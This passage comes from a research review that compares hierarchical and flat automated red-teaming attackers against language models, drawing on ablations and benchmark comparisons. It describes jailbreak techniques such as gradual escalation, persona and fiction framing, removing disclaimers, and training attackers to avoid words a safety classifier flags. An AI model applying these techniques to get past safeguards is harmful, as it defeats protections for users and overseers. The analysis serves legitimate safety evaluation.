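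Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of hierarchy's benefit on these tasks came from exploration. The evidence is good, though the flat replacements still had some structure. Explore & Exploit drew its goals from x–y coordinates that the researchers had chosen as a good description of the tasks. Both replacements also did worse when their policies shared one network, so separate modules seem to help even when none of them directs the others. The researchers limit their conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested, and did not examine whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks.

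### Later evidence on when hierarchy helps

A more recent experiment points the same way. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) studied option-critic, a method that learns options from reward, in a small grid of four rooms. Researchers had long known that adding options improved the method's results. Liu and Jing found that a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about three-fifths of the grid's squares, because one lucky early result could fix its choice there permanently. With a single option, the method took 306.7 steps on average to reach the goal. Adding 10% random actions for the second half of training cut this to 55.4 steps, measured with the randomness switched off, which is close to the 56.4 steps it took with eight options and no added exploration.

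In a variant of the task with a penalty for every step, Liu and Jing found that extra options compensated for one another's errors. Individual options were wrong in about 59% of squares regardless of how many options there were, but the share of squares in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When training included exploration, a single option was wrong in 37 of the 103 squares instead of 62, and adding options then made performance worse.

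A hierarchy could hide a similar defect in red teaming. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning often suffer mode collapse, in which they settle on one kind of message, and Belaire and colleagues report that the planner's guides help prevent it. Part of a planner's measured benefit may therefore come from correcting this defect in the executor. By Liu and Jing's reasoning, the way to test this is to fix mode collapse in the flat attacker first and then see whether adding a planner still helps.

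Exploration cannot explain every result. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained agents on fixed datasets of up to a billion steps, so no agent could explore. On a task in which a robot arm moves eight cubes, methods without a hierarchical policy struggled to score above zero. A two-level policy that only imitated the data did better. Park and colleagues argue that choosing a subgoal and moving towards it are two simpler functions to learn than choosing the right next movement towards a distant goal. On other tasks, multi-step rewards greatly improved an agent without a hierarchical policy. de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, also found that hierarchy helped after they removed exploration and generalisation from the comparison. Their method passes information about a reward back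 over several steps at once to the earlier decisions that led to it.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a flat agent's search failing. The researchers trained sequence models to imitate agents that visit coloured locations in order. New tasks required longer sequences in unfamiliar orders, with one reward at the very end. Sampling one action at a time succeeded about once in a million tries, and standard reinforcement learning failed. A second network learned the tasks by steering the model's internal activations, holding each setting until it was time for a new subgoal. When the researchers forced this network to change its setting at every step, it still began with a high success rate but failed to improve. It found successes but didn't learn efficiently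 from them, so hierarchy helped with training as well as exploration here. The tasks, set in a grid world and on a simulated robot, were built to have subgoals.

Formal results also favor hierarchy under certain conditions. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) describes simple cases where learning with options provably leads to much smaller regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. Jonsson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of episodes a hierarchical learner needs on goal-reaching tasks with sparse rewards. This bound is lower than the one for a comparable flat learner by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. In a building of four rooms that work alike, the factor would be four, because the hierarchical learner can use what it learns in one room in all the others. But the flat learner in this comparison treats every state as unrelated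 to the others. A flat attacker built on a language model already applies lessons from one conversation to similar ones, so it should be at less of a disadvantage.

The number of options matters in theory too, as it did in the search example. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) gives error bounds for learning from a fixed dataset. Without a hierarchy, the bound grows with √(|A| / (1 − γ)³), where |A| is the number of actions and γ, just below 1, is the weight on future reward. With a hierarchy, the higher level's term in the bound grows with √(|Ω| / (1 − γⁿ)³), where |Ω| is the number of options and n is the number of steps each lasts. For γ close to 1, 1 − γⁿ is about n(1 − γ), so with everything else equal, the higher level's term is smaller only if |Ω| is less than about n³|A|. With ten actions and five-step options,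 that allows up to 1,250 options, but there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences, so a hierarchy that had to offer all of them would have a worse bound than no hierarchy. Experiments in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (2023) are consistent with this, as extra options helped an agent only when they simplified its problem.

### Predictions for red teaming

If planners mainly improve exploration, flat attackers that explore better should close most of the gap. A developer could train several flat attackers separately and alternate between them, as Switching Ensemble does, or have one attacker try many continuations of the same conversation. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) takes the second approach, expanding a tree of possible dialogues during training and pruning its branches. Its single policy writes out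 its reasoning before each message. This reasoning may also provide some of the benefit that Park and colleagues found in subgoals, which they compare to a language model's chain of thought. OpenAI's GPT‑Red, which has no imposed split between strategy and execution, is a larger test of the same prediction.

The gap may start smaller than it did for the robots. An untrained robot explores by twitching its joints, and almost no sequence of twitches gets it through a maze. But a language model can write a coherent role-play on its first attempt. Planners should help most where this advantage disappears, either because reinforcement learning has narrowed the range of attacks the attacker tries or because success depends on a long series of moves with no reward until the end.

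A shadow experiment could test this directly. Researchers would train a flat attacker on a mixture of its own conversations and those of a two-level attacker, with the planner's guides removed, and then compare the two attackers on fresh goals. If the flat attacker caught up, the planner would have helped by finding attacks that a flat policy could carry out. If it still did worse after seeing successful examples, the split would be helping learning or execution in a way that exploration doesn't explain. No known experiment has tested this on red-teaming attackers. The ablations by Belaire and colleagues remove or freeze one level, which shows that the level matters but not which explanation is right.

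Theory also predicts that planners that work in natural language will miss failures triggered by meaningless strings, such as the suffixes that GCG finds. Belaire and colleagues report an average perplexity of 13.3 for the attacks from their free-writing planner, so a typical token had a probability of about one in 13. If the executor gives each token of a 20-token nonsense suffix a probability of one in 100,000, it will write that suffix about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Even if 10⁵⁰ different suffixes worked, the chance of writing any of them would be negligible. Flat attackers that write fluent prose, such as PAIR, should miss these failures too, so the cause is the use of natural language, not the split. A two-level attacker could find them if its planner could choose to run a token-level search.

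## Experiments that remove one level from the same attacker

The most direct way to measure what a planner contributes is an ablation, in which researchers remove or freeze one level of a working two-level attacker and run the rest against the same target, with the same judge and number of attempts. Any lost successes are due to that level, unless the change also removed something else. Belaire and colleagues ran the most complete experiment of this kind. Their planner supplies more than a strategy, so an ablation can easily remove something else along with it.

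### Inside the hierarchical attacker

Let s be the conversation so far, a the attacker's next message, v the target's reply, and s′ the next state of the Markov decision process, which is the conversation with both messages added. The target generates its reply one token at a time, so the probability of reaching s′ is the product of the probabilities that the target gives to each token of v. The attacker has no access to these probabilities and has to learn from the replies it gets.

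During training, each turn has five steps:

1. The planner produces a guide g. In the free-writing version, its instructions call for fewer than 25 tokens.
2. The executor writes the message a, drawing each token from a distribution that depends on s, g and the tokens already written.
3. The target replies with v.
4. Llama Guard scores the harm in the message and in the reply.
5. Two critics, one for each level, turn these scores into estimates of long-term value. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then shifts each level toward choices that its critic rates highly.

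The planner's critic estimates how much reward will follow from a guide, now and later:

Q₁(s, g) = E[R(v) − R(a) + γ · V₁(s′)].

R is the harm score (from 0 to 1), V₁(s′) is the value the planner can expect from the next state onward, and γ is 0.99. Suppose a reply scores 0.9. If the message that prompted it scored 0.1, the reward for the turn is 0.8, but if the message was openly harmful and scored 0.8, the reward is only 0.1. A harmless opening that gets no immediate reward but leads to a reward of 0.8 two turns later is worth 0.99² × 0.8, or about 0.78. The critic can therefore favour a harmless opening over an immediate request that would probably fail.

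The executor's critic has a harder job, because a message may contain a hundred tokens and receives only one score. That score is

G(a) = R(v) − R(a) + J(g, a),

where J is the cosine similarity between the guide and the message. To divide the score among the tokens, Belaire and colleagues hide some of them and recalculate G. A token's credit is the average of G(a) − G(a − m) over all the masks m that hide it.

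For example, a message with R(v) = 0.9, R(a) = 0.3 and J = 0.5 has G = 1.1. Hiding a word that reveals the harmful purpose might lower R(a) to 0.1 and change nothing else. G would rise to 1.3, so that word gets a credit of −0.2, and the executor learns to avoid it. Hiding a different word might lower R(v) to 0.6, because Llama Guard judges the reply in the context of the message. G would fall to 0.8, so that word gets a credit of +0.3.

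Masking one token at a time can miss words that have the same effect. In the researchers' example, a sentence calls for mutiny against a pirate and the theft of his ship, and it stops being hostile only when both verbs are masked. They therefore mask pairs of tokens too. A 100-token message has 4,950 pairs, so they use only the tokens that receive the most attention in Llama Guard. Ten such tokens give 45 pairs and ten single masks. In an earlier version of the paper, this scheme beat three simpler ones: masking without pairs, dividing the score equally among the tokens, and giving the last tokens the most credit.

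The masking reuses the target's original reply and never sends the shortened message to see whether the target would have answered differently. The credits therefore reflect how Llama Guard scores the exchange, which is only a rough guide to which words persuaded the target. Llama Guard also supplies the reward throughout training, so some of what the attacker learns may be how to trigger Llama Guard.

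### The ablation

The experiment uses goals from HarmBench, five attempts per goal, and Llama-3.1-8B as the target. A "frozen" level stays as it was before training.

| Version | Planner | Executor | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | trained | trained | 75.2% |
| Planner frozen | untrained | trained | 47.0% |
| Executor frozen | trained | untrained | 40.7% |
| Executor alone | none | trained | 31.2% |
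| No training | untrained | untrained | 2.1% |

Adding an untrained planner to the trained executor raises the success rate from 31.2% to 47.0%, and training that planner adds about 28 points more. These results come from five separately trained models tested on five samples of 100 goals, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

Training the executor matters at least as much. With a trained planner, it raises the success rate by 34.5 points, from 40.7% to 75.2%. Without it, even good strategies fail on many goals where the full system succeeds.

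The two kinds of training also overlap. The half-trained versions' success rates add up to 87.7%, but the full system reaches only 75.2%. If the full system breaks every goal that either half-trained version breaks, their successes must overlap on at least 12.5% of the goals. On those goals, either better strategy or better execution is enough.

Training a single level of this system is not enough to beat the best alternatives. In the paper's main results for the same setting, WildTeaming, which combines jailbreak tactics and filters the results with a classifier, scored 65.0% and X-Teaming scored 50.5%, both ahead of the frozen versions. The claim in the table's caption that each frozen version beats the baselines holds against PAIR, at about 39%, and the weaker baselines, but not against these two.

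### What else the executor lost

Only the planner receives the goal, so anything the executor learns about it comes from the guide. In the template version, each template has a slot for the original question, so the guide states the goal outright. The paper does not state what the executor was told when it ran alone.

If the executor was told nothing, the 31.2% comes from an attacker that didn't know what it was supposed to elicit. Such an attacker could still succeed, because an episode counts as a success if any reply up to the limit is harmful, even if that reply doesn't serve the goal. In one of the paper's sample dialogues, the goal concerns self-harm, but the harmful reply describes bullying other people.

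The 16 points from an untrained planner are therefore hard to interpret. They may come from having a strategy, or from the planner passing on the subject of the attack. A fair flat version would have the goal in its own prompt and go through the same training.

The executor may also have been poorly prepared to work without a planner. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers represented a flat agent by leaving every guide blank, and they used the same pretrained executor however many templates the planner had. An executor that has learned to follow instructions will probably do badly with a blank one. In that experiment, adding templates improved results only slightly, but removing them all made attacks 60% to 80% less successful. If variety of strategy were the main benefit, more templates should have helped more. These results fit an executor that needs some instruction, almost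 regardless of which one.

Removing the planner may also have removed its critic. During training, the executor writes several candidate messages in parallel, and the system usually sends the one this critic rates highest. Without the critic, the executor would have lost not only its source of strategy but also a filter on its messages, which a flat attacker could have too.

The 44-point gap between the full system and the executor alone reflects everything the planner adds, so the share due to strategy could be much smaller. The 28-point gain from training the planner is better evidence that strategy helps, because the frozen planner also had the goal and could pass it on. But training may have taught the planner to state the goal more clearly as well as to choose better approaches.

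### Targets with and without a memory

The ablation appears to use a target that receives only the latest message, since the full system's 75.2% equals its score against that target in the main results. Belaire and colleagues call such a target myopic, and they argue that researchers should stop relying on this setting because a real chatbot reads the whole conversation. The setting also limits what their ablation can show, because a myopic target treats every message as the start of a new conversation, so an innocent opening cannot prepare it for a later request. The planner can still learn from earlier replies, but most of the benefit of planning several turns ahead is lost.

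The main results cover both kinds of target. One of the attackers compared is Ferret, a version of Rainbow Teaming that ranks its candidate prompts by predicted success.

| Attacker | 5 attempts, no history | 5 attempts, with history | 30 attempts, no history | 30 attempts, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.2% | 62.5% | 99.9% | 95–97% |
| WildTeaming | 65.0% | 10.3% | 96.0% | 76.0% |
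| PAIR | 38.8% | 22.6% | 93.0% | 52.5% |
| Ferret | 31.3% | 23.8% | 93.0% | 82.5% |

Against the myopic target, PAIR is 36 points behind the full system after five attempts and 7 points behind after thirty. With more attempts, a flat attacker reaches almost as many goals, as one would expect if the two-level attacker mainly saves time. When the target can read the history, PAIR is 40 points behind after five attempts and still more than 40 behind after thirty.

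The planner may not explain the second result, because PAIR was designed for fresh conversations. Belaire and colleagues put all the attempts into one conversation, where every failed request remains visible and can make the target more likely to refuse the next. In most products, any user can avoid this by opening a new chat after a refusal. WildTeaming's fall from 65.0% to 10.3% suggests that attacks designed for single use work much less well when their failures accumulate.

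The earlier version of the paper does test the agent with its guides removed against a target that reads the conversation history. With thirty attempts on HarmBench, the agent with blank guides succeeded on 35.0% of goals against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 97.0% for the agent with templates. Against GPT-4o, the rates were 12.5% and 43.5%. The planner's bundle therefore helps at least as much in real conversations as it does against a myopic target, though it is again uncertain what the blank-guide agent knew.

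### Free strategies against ten templates

Replacing the planner with a more restricted one avoids most of these problems because the executor still receives a guide. Eight of the ten templates give the attacker a persona, such as a journalist, a student or a technical expert. The other two have the attacker ask the target to clarify an earlier statement or explain why it responds as it does.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the free-writing planner and the template planner did about equally well with thirty attempts, scoring 95.0% and 96.0%, though the appendix lists 97.0% for both. On GPT-4o, which neither planner had trained against, the free-writing planner scored 55.0% and the template planner 43.5%.

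On Llama, personas and follow-up questions, both old techniques, were enough to succeed on nearly every goal. The tie there shows only that the free-writing planner had almost no room to improve on them. HarmBench on an 8-billion-parameter model is too easy a test to show whether inventing strategies matters.

The GPT-4o result looks like better evidence for free strategies, but the earlier version of the paper reports the same 55.0% for a planner that picked one of the templates and had a language model revise the wording for grammar and coherence. If both figures come from the same run, the 11.5-point gain may reflect better phrasing of familiar strategies.

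Belaire and colleagues also report attack diversity scores of 0.92 for the free-writing planner, 0.85 for the templates and 0.55 for the executor alone. The executor's low score fits their explanation that guides prevent mode collapse. But a persona changes a message's vocabulary whether or not it exploits a different weakness, and padding alone can raise scores based on embeddings. On Llama, the free-writing planner had no more successes than the templates, despite its higher diversity score.

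### GALA and its new tactics

GALA, described in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), allows a different kind of ablation. A single language model, Qwen2.5-72B, both selects the tactic and writes the message, but the system learns about tactics and wording separately. After a success, it may add a tactic to its knowledge base and update its notes on which tactics suit which goals. After a failure, it writes suggestions for better wording and uses them only when it retries the same goal. The researchers restrict wording advice in this way because they expect it to generalise badly, whereas a tactic that works for one goal may well work for others.

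At each turn, GALA also records how close it is to the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, what information is missing, which tactics it has tried and how the target last reacted. It has five turns per conversation and one retry. The test used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful goals, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and GPT-4 as the final judge.

| Learning | ASR | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.22 |
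| Tactics only | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Wording only | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.24 |

With both kinds of learning together, the attacker reaches seven more goals out of 100. If the runs were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about five points, so the gain could easily be luck. With either kind alone, it reaches three more goals, which is too few to distinguish from no effect. With unlimited retries, the success rate reached 0.91, while diversity fell back to 0.23.

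This experiment removes learning but keeps the choice of tactic. The version without learning still selects from a list of tactics at every turn, so its score of 0.80 includes whatever that choice contributes. GOAT, an earlier attacker that selects from a fixed pool of tactics, also scored 0.80 on this target when Chen and colleagues gave it the same starting list.

The diversity figures have a similar problem. Diversity here is the average embedding distance between successful conversations about the same goal, over three runs. GALA scored 0.24 and GOAT 0.19, and Chen and colleagues attribute GALA's higher scores to its ability to create strategies and refine its choices. But GALA without learning scored 0.22, so more than half of its lead over GOAT was present before it learned any tactics.

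The choice of attacker model mattered far more than learning. When GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced Qwen, GALA's success rate on the same target fell from 0.87 to 0.51. The weaker model's estimates of its progress were less accurate, and even when it picked a suitable tactic, it often wrote messages so direct that the target detected their purpose. This agrees with the frozen-executor result in Belaire and colleagues' ablation that a sound strategy achieves little unless the model writing the messages is capable.

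Chen and colleagues claim that GALA found new kinds of attack, and they give two examples. They call the first, "Direct Language Amplification", a "brand-new" tactic that fits none of the six categories in GALA's starting list. In the example, the attacker and the target are already working on a fictional script when the attacker asks the target to make the language more pointed and remove disclaimers and ethical remarks.

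Both halves of that request fit categories on GALA's starting list. The fiction belongs to "Request Framing". Removing disclaimers belongs to "Output Format", and GALA does it in another conversation shown in the paper, under the label "Output Format-Subtraction". The remaining element is a blunter request for the harmful content. The starting list comes from a taxonomy of human attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), which also has a category for plain requests, "Direct Request". GALA's list omits that category, so part of the new tactic may look new only because the list was incomplete.

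On the three grades of novelty, this is a new instance that combines known techniques. Crescendo already escalates gradually in a similar way, which weakens the argument that getting an acceptable draft first and then sharpening it is a new way of building attacks and deserves the middle grade. The experiment doesn't support the highest grade, because nobody fixed the target's weakness to fictional framing and then tried the tactic again.

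The second example, "Private Candid Discussion", asks for an email in which one office worker shares biased opinions with a trusted colleague. Chen and colleagues class it as a variety of Request Framing. Like the pirate scene in the discount-code example, it appeals to fiction, but in a new setting. A third label, "Personal Connection", appears in their sample conversation, where the attacker says a friend's experience inspired the project. The starting list's definition of Request Framing already includes emotionally charged scenarios. A system that names its own tactics will tend to produce new names faster than it finds new techniques.

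### Auto-RT and the training of a planner

Auto-RT (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes from a different group than AutoDAN-Turbo. It uses two copies of Vicuna-7B. The first generates a strategy, which is an instruction for rephrasing requests, and the second applies it to a harmful goal. Reinforcement learning trains only the first. The strategy generator is not given the goal, so a good strategy has to work on many goals without adjustment. Each attack is a single message.

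The ablations remove two aids to the planner's training but keep both levels. The first aid, early termination, penalizes the attacker and stops an attempt before it reaches the target if the strategy repeats earlier ones or the rephrased request has drifted from its original meaning. The second lets the attacker earn reward even when a well-defended target refuses everything. The researchers weaken a copy of the target by fine-tuning it on harmful data, and the attacker earns one point for breaking the copy and two for breaking both.

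A copy that is too weak gives misleading rewards. To choose a suitable copy, the researchers make a series of increasingly weak ones and look for attacks that succeed on one copy but fail on a weaker one. A sudden increase in these reversals suggests that the fine-tuning has begun to damage the model, so they use the last copy before the increase.

They also use an unusual measure of success. They take the 100 best strategies and average each one's success over goals held back from training, so the score reflects how broadly a single strategy works. The table shows their results averaged over sixteen open models. For the last column, they defended each target against the strategies found in the first round, then attacked again.

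| Training | Success | Similarity of strategies | Success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8% | 0.57 | 16.0% |
| With early termination | 24.7% | 0.52 | 38.3% |
| With the weakened copy | 29.2% | 0.61 | 38.3% |
| With both | 38.4% | 0.52 | 38.2% |

In the 2025 results, the two aids together raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 points over plain reinforcement learning, well above the sum of their separate gains. In the conference version of *Auto-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this improvement as "up to 16.63%", but the largest gain was 42 points, on the small model Gemma 2 2B. The aids made almost no difference on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

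Every row has the same two levels, so these gains come from better search by the planner. This partly supports the exploration explanation. The plain version also had a strategy generator but did poorly on most targets, so a split alone did not guarantee good exploration. A flat attacker could also use both aids, and the experiment does not show how it would compare.

The two aids had opposite effects on variety. Early termination made the strategies less alike, as expected from a rule that penalises repetition. Rewards from the weakened copy made them more alike on average, although Liu and colleagues write that both aids increase diversity. An attacker that is rewarded more often is more likely to repeat the strategies that earned the rewards.

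The last column comes closest to the repair test. Plain reinforcement learning lost about a quarter of its success after the defence, while the full system lost almost none. The full system therefore found strategies that training against its first set had not blocked. Methods based on human-written prompts lost more. AutoDAN, which evolves such prompts with a genetic algorithm, fell from 55.2% to 17.9%, and a fixed collection of human templates fell from 37.4% to 13.2%. The fixed collection could not adapt, so its fall is weak evidence of a planner's value.

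Some of the second-round results cast doubt on the repair. With early termination alone, average success rose from 24.7% to 38.3% after the defence, and on Gemma 2 2B it rose from 7.4% to 47.5%. A successful repair should not make a target easier to attack. The defence may have damaged some targets, or the second search may have succeeded more by chance or been more thorough than the first. The full system's score on R2D2, a model its developers had trained to resist automated attacks, rose from 12.5% to 41.8%. The researchers take this as evidence of weaknesses in R2D2's original defence, but it could equally be a side effect of the new defence.

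### Successes, strategies and failure classes

Ablations can show that a component contributes to success under particular conditions. Belaire and colleagues' results are good evidence that training their planner contributes, and Auto-RT's results are good evidence that a planner benefits from help with exploration. Neither group sorted the successful attacks by which property of the target they exploited, so the 44-point gap between the full system and its executor alone could reflect dozens of new weaknesses or none.

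For at least 44 of every 100 goals, only the full system succeeded. Researchers could tell the executor alone what those goals are, give it many more attempts at them, and compare the techniques that worked for it with those that worked for the full system. Whoever labels the techniques would not know which version used them.

A repair test could also isolate the planner's contribution if the target were repaired using the flat version's successful attacks. Auto-RT's second round used the attacker's own earlier strategies, which tests only whether that attacker can keep finding new ones. If the full system could still break a target repaired against the flat version, and a flat attacker could not, that would suggest the planner had found a new class of failure. The test would probably need only modest compute at this scale, since Belaire and colleagues trained their executor's adapters in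 ten hours on two GPUs.

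## Comparisons under equal budgets and judges

An ablation compares a two-level attacker with an incomplete copy of itself. A harder test is to compare it with a flat attacker that was designed to work well, giving both the same goals, target, budget and judge. X-Teaming and Crescendo suit this comparison because both hold multi-turn conversations and read the target's latest reply before writing the next message. The main difference is that X-Teaming plans new strategies for every goal, while Crescendo always escalates gradually.

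### How the two attackers search

Besides its planner and executor, X-Teaming has a verifier and a prompt optimiser. The verifier, GPT-4o, scores the replies, and only a 5 out of 5 counts as success. If a reply scores lower than the previous one, the optimiser rewrites the message that produced it. It uses TextGrad, in which a language model criticises the message and then revises it. In their standard settings, Rahman and colleagues run 10 of the 50 plans, picked at random, each in a new conversation of up to seven turns. Rewrites count towards the seven turns, so each goal gets at most 70 messages.

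X-Teaming measures what extra plans and rewrites contribute when attacking a copy of Llama-3-8B with added training against multi-turn attacks. With 10 plans and no rewrites, the attack succeeded on 70.7% of goals. Success rose to 97.6% with either 40 plans or 10 plans and up to two rewrites per turn. On this target, then, better wording helped as much as 30 more strategies. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably used 41 goals, too few to separate settings that differ by a few points.

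Crescendo uses a fixed set of instructions with a few worked examples instead of a planner. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, the program rewrites a message if the target flatly refuses and otherwise continues to the next turn.

A single strategy can still be effective. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes automated Crescendo attacks on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Each attack could take up to ten turns and back out of ten failed exchanges. The judge scored 54.2% of the attacks as successful, whereas unfamiliar single-turn attacks had averaged 3.8% in earlier tests. The judge did not always apply the researchers' definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand to check.

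### Why one attacker scores both 96% and 2%

X-Teaming's published success rates vary widely. Rahman and colleagues report 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. In their tests of EvoFlint, Qiao and colleagues found a mean of 44.0% for X-Teaming over four targets. Belaire and colleagues found 2.0% on GPT-5.4-mini when that model could read the whole conversation, and 10.0% when it saw only the latest message.

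Newer targets account for part of the fall. The 44.0% averages 76.1% on Qwen3-32B and 62.3% on GPT-4o with 20.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.4% on GPT-5.4. The Claude figure covers just 94 of the 159 goals because the run did not finish in time.

But all four groups also ran X-Teaming on GPT-4o, which makes it possible to hold the target roughly constant.

| Test on GPT-4o | Model writing the messages | Budget per goal | Judge | ASR |
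|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | 10 conversations of up to 7 turns | GPT-4o, five-point scale | 94.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger budget | Qwen-2.5-32B | 50 messages, up to 10 plans | GPT-4o, five-point scale | 87.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, smaller budget | Qwen-2.5-32B | 10 messages, 1 plan | GPT-4o, five-point scale | 71.7% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B, altered so that it doesn't refuse | X-Teaming's published settings | GPT-4o, five-point scale | 62.3% |
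| Belaire and colleagues | not stated | 1 conversation of 30 turns | Llama Guard | 17.5% |

OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the tests, and the groups did not all use the same sample of HarmBench goals. Neither seems likely to explain a fall from 94.3% to 17.5%.

The attacker model is the most obvious difference between the first and fourth rows. Qiao and colleagues kept X-Teaming's published settings and judging method but replaced the model that writes the messages, and the success rate was 32 points lower. GALA's success rate fell by a similar amount when its developers gave it a weaker model.

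Budgets differ even more. X-Teaming reached 96.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an enlarged configuration of 50 plans of ten turns each, or up to 500 messages per goal. The test on GPT-5.4-mini allowed five messages in one conversation, which is barely enough for one short plan, and X-Teaming could not abandon a failing plan and start over. On GPT-4o it had 30 turns, but still in a single conversation, with every earlier refusal still in the target's context.

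The judges also disagree. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 agreed with their GPT-4o judge on 69% of results, and disagreements can raise or lower the score. Papers can also use the same judge with different thresholds. *ATTCK-R* (2026) keeps X-Teaming's GPT-4o verifier but counts a score of 3 as a violation and a score of 4 or 5 as a severe one. A conversation whose best reply scores 4 is a failed attack under X-Teaming's original rule but a severe violation under *ATTCK-R*'s.

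Some of the gap may come from adapting X-Teaming to a new set-up. Belaire and colleagues report that it succeeded 86.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but 22.1% on Llama-3.1-70B, with the same 30-turn limit and judge. Rahman and colleagues found almost equal rates, 85.5% and 84.9%, on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. A 64-point difference in one study and almost none in the other suggests that the two groups ran slightly different attackers, although a bigger model may also be harder to attack.

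### Five attacks under common limits

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to remove these differences. They divide every multi-turn attack into five modules that a researcher can exchange:

- The attack strategy gives the conversation its overall direction.
- Prompt generation writes each new message.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.
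- The evaluation function judges the replies.

The comparison covers X-Teaming, Crescendo and three other attacks. Chain of Attack (CoA) writes a series of prompts in advance and moves the conversation steadily closer in meaning to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) also writes its prompts in advance and relies on the target's compliance with small requests to make larger ones harder to refuse. ActorBreaker picks "actors" related to the goal and builds a conversation around each. All five use Qwen-2.5-32B to write messages and pursue the same 159 HarmBench goals.

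Each attack had two budgets. The abundant one allowed 50 messages to the target and roughly as many plans or retries as the attack's inventors intended. The limited one allowed ten messages, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. Conversations could last up to five turns under either budget.

The researchers first judged the abundant-budget results with each attack's own judge, then counted a success only if three judges agreed: the five-point scale shared by X-Teaming, Crescendo and ActorBreaker, and the yes-or-no judges from CoA and FITD. They also applied the stricter rule to the limited-budget results. On GPT-5, these choices completely change the ranking.

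| Attack on GPT-5 | Own judge, abundant | Own judge, limited | All three judges, abundant | All three judges, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

With an abundant budget, CoA looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo when scored by CoA's own judge, but Crescendo is well ahead under the strictest conditions. When all three judges must agree, the abundant-budget scores of CoA and FITD fall the most, by 60 and 59 points. CoA's judge found fewer than half as many FITD successes as FITD's own judge did, so a judge that comes with an attack may be especially lenient towards it.

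The three judges are not independent, however, because all of them are GPT-4o with different instructions. Their agreement cannot rule out mistakes that GPT-4o makes whatever its instructions. GPT-4o is also one of the four targets.

The budget affects X-Teaming much more than it affects Crescendo. On GPT-5, X-Teaming falls from 56.6% to 31.8% by the five-point scale when the budget shrinks, while Crescendo stays near 24%. The smaller budget leaves X-Teaming with a single plan, so it loses the choice between strategies that its planner was designed to provide. Crescendo gains little from extra messages because it can use them to retry refused messages more often but never to open a second conversation.

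With all three judges, the two attackers compare as follows.

| Target | Crescendo, limited | X-Teaming, limited | Crescendo, abundant | X-Teaming, abundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 19.0% | 37.7% |

Under the limited budget, Crescendo leads on three targets, and X-Teaming leads by 11 goals on GPT-5, the hardest. CoA comes third on all four. The top two differ by 4 to 8 points on each target. With 159 goals, the standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so no single gap is conclusive.

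Zhang and colleagues emphasise this limited-budget ranking, but with an abundant budget the planner, X-Teaming, leads on all four targets. Its 19-point lead on GPT-5 is too large to be luck. One explanation is that trying more strategies succeeds on more goals. Another is that X-Teaming gets up to ten fresh conversations, compared with one for Crescendo.

### Many strategies, or one strategy many times

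The researchers separated these explanations with a further experiment, the closest published test of whether a planner's variety is useful. They gave both attackers X-Teaming's refinement and flow control and up to 15 runs at each goal, dropping a goal once an attacker had achieved it. X-Teaming's prompt generator used a different plan from its list in every run. Crescendo's generator used the same strategy throughout, so its runs varied only through random sampling, at a temperature of 1.2 to make unlikely wordings more common.

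Crescendo, which repeated one strategy 15 times, reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming, which worked through 15 planned strategies, improved more slowly and ended at about the same rate.

The list also added less variety than its personas suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar messages were across different runs at the same goal, with higher scores meaning more alike. On GPT-4o, opening messages scored 0.77 for X-Teaming and 0.81 for Crescendo. Averaged over all turns, the scores were 0.81 and 0.82 on GPT-4o, and 0.78 for both methods on Llama-3-70B. Conversations that begin with different personas seem to converge as they approach the same harmful request.

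This is good evidence that restarts explain much of X-Teaming's advantage under the abundant budget. It is weaker evidence that strategy doesn't matter, because Crescendo's one strategy is unusually good. People found it by experimenting with chatbots, whereas X-Teaming's planner had to write its own. The result might be different if the fixed strategy were mediocre, or if the target had been trained specifically to resist gradual escalation.

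### What equal success rates leave open

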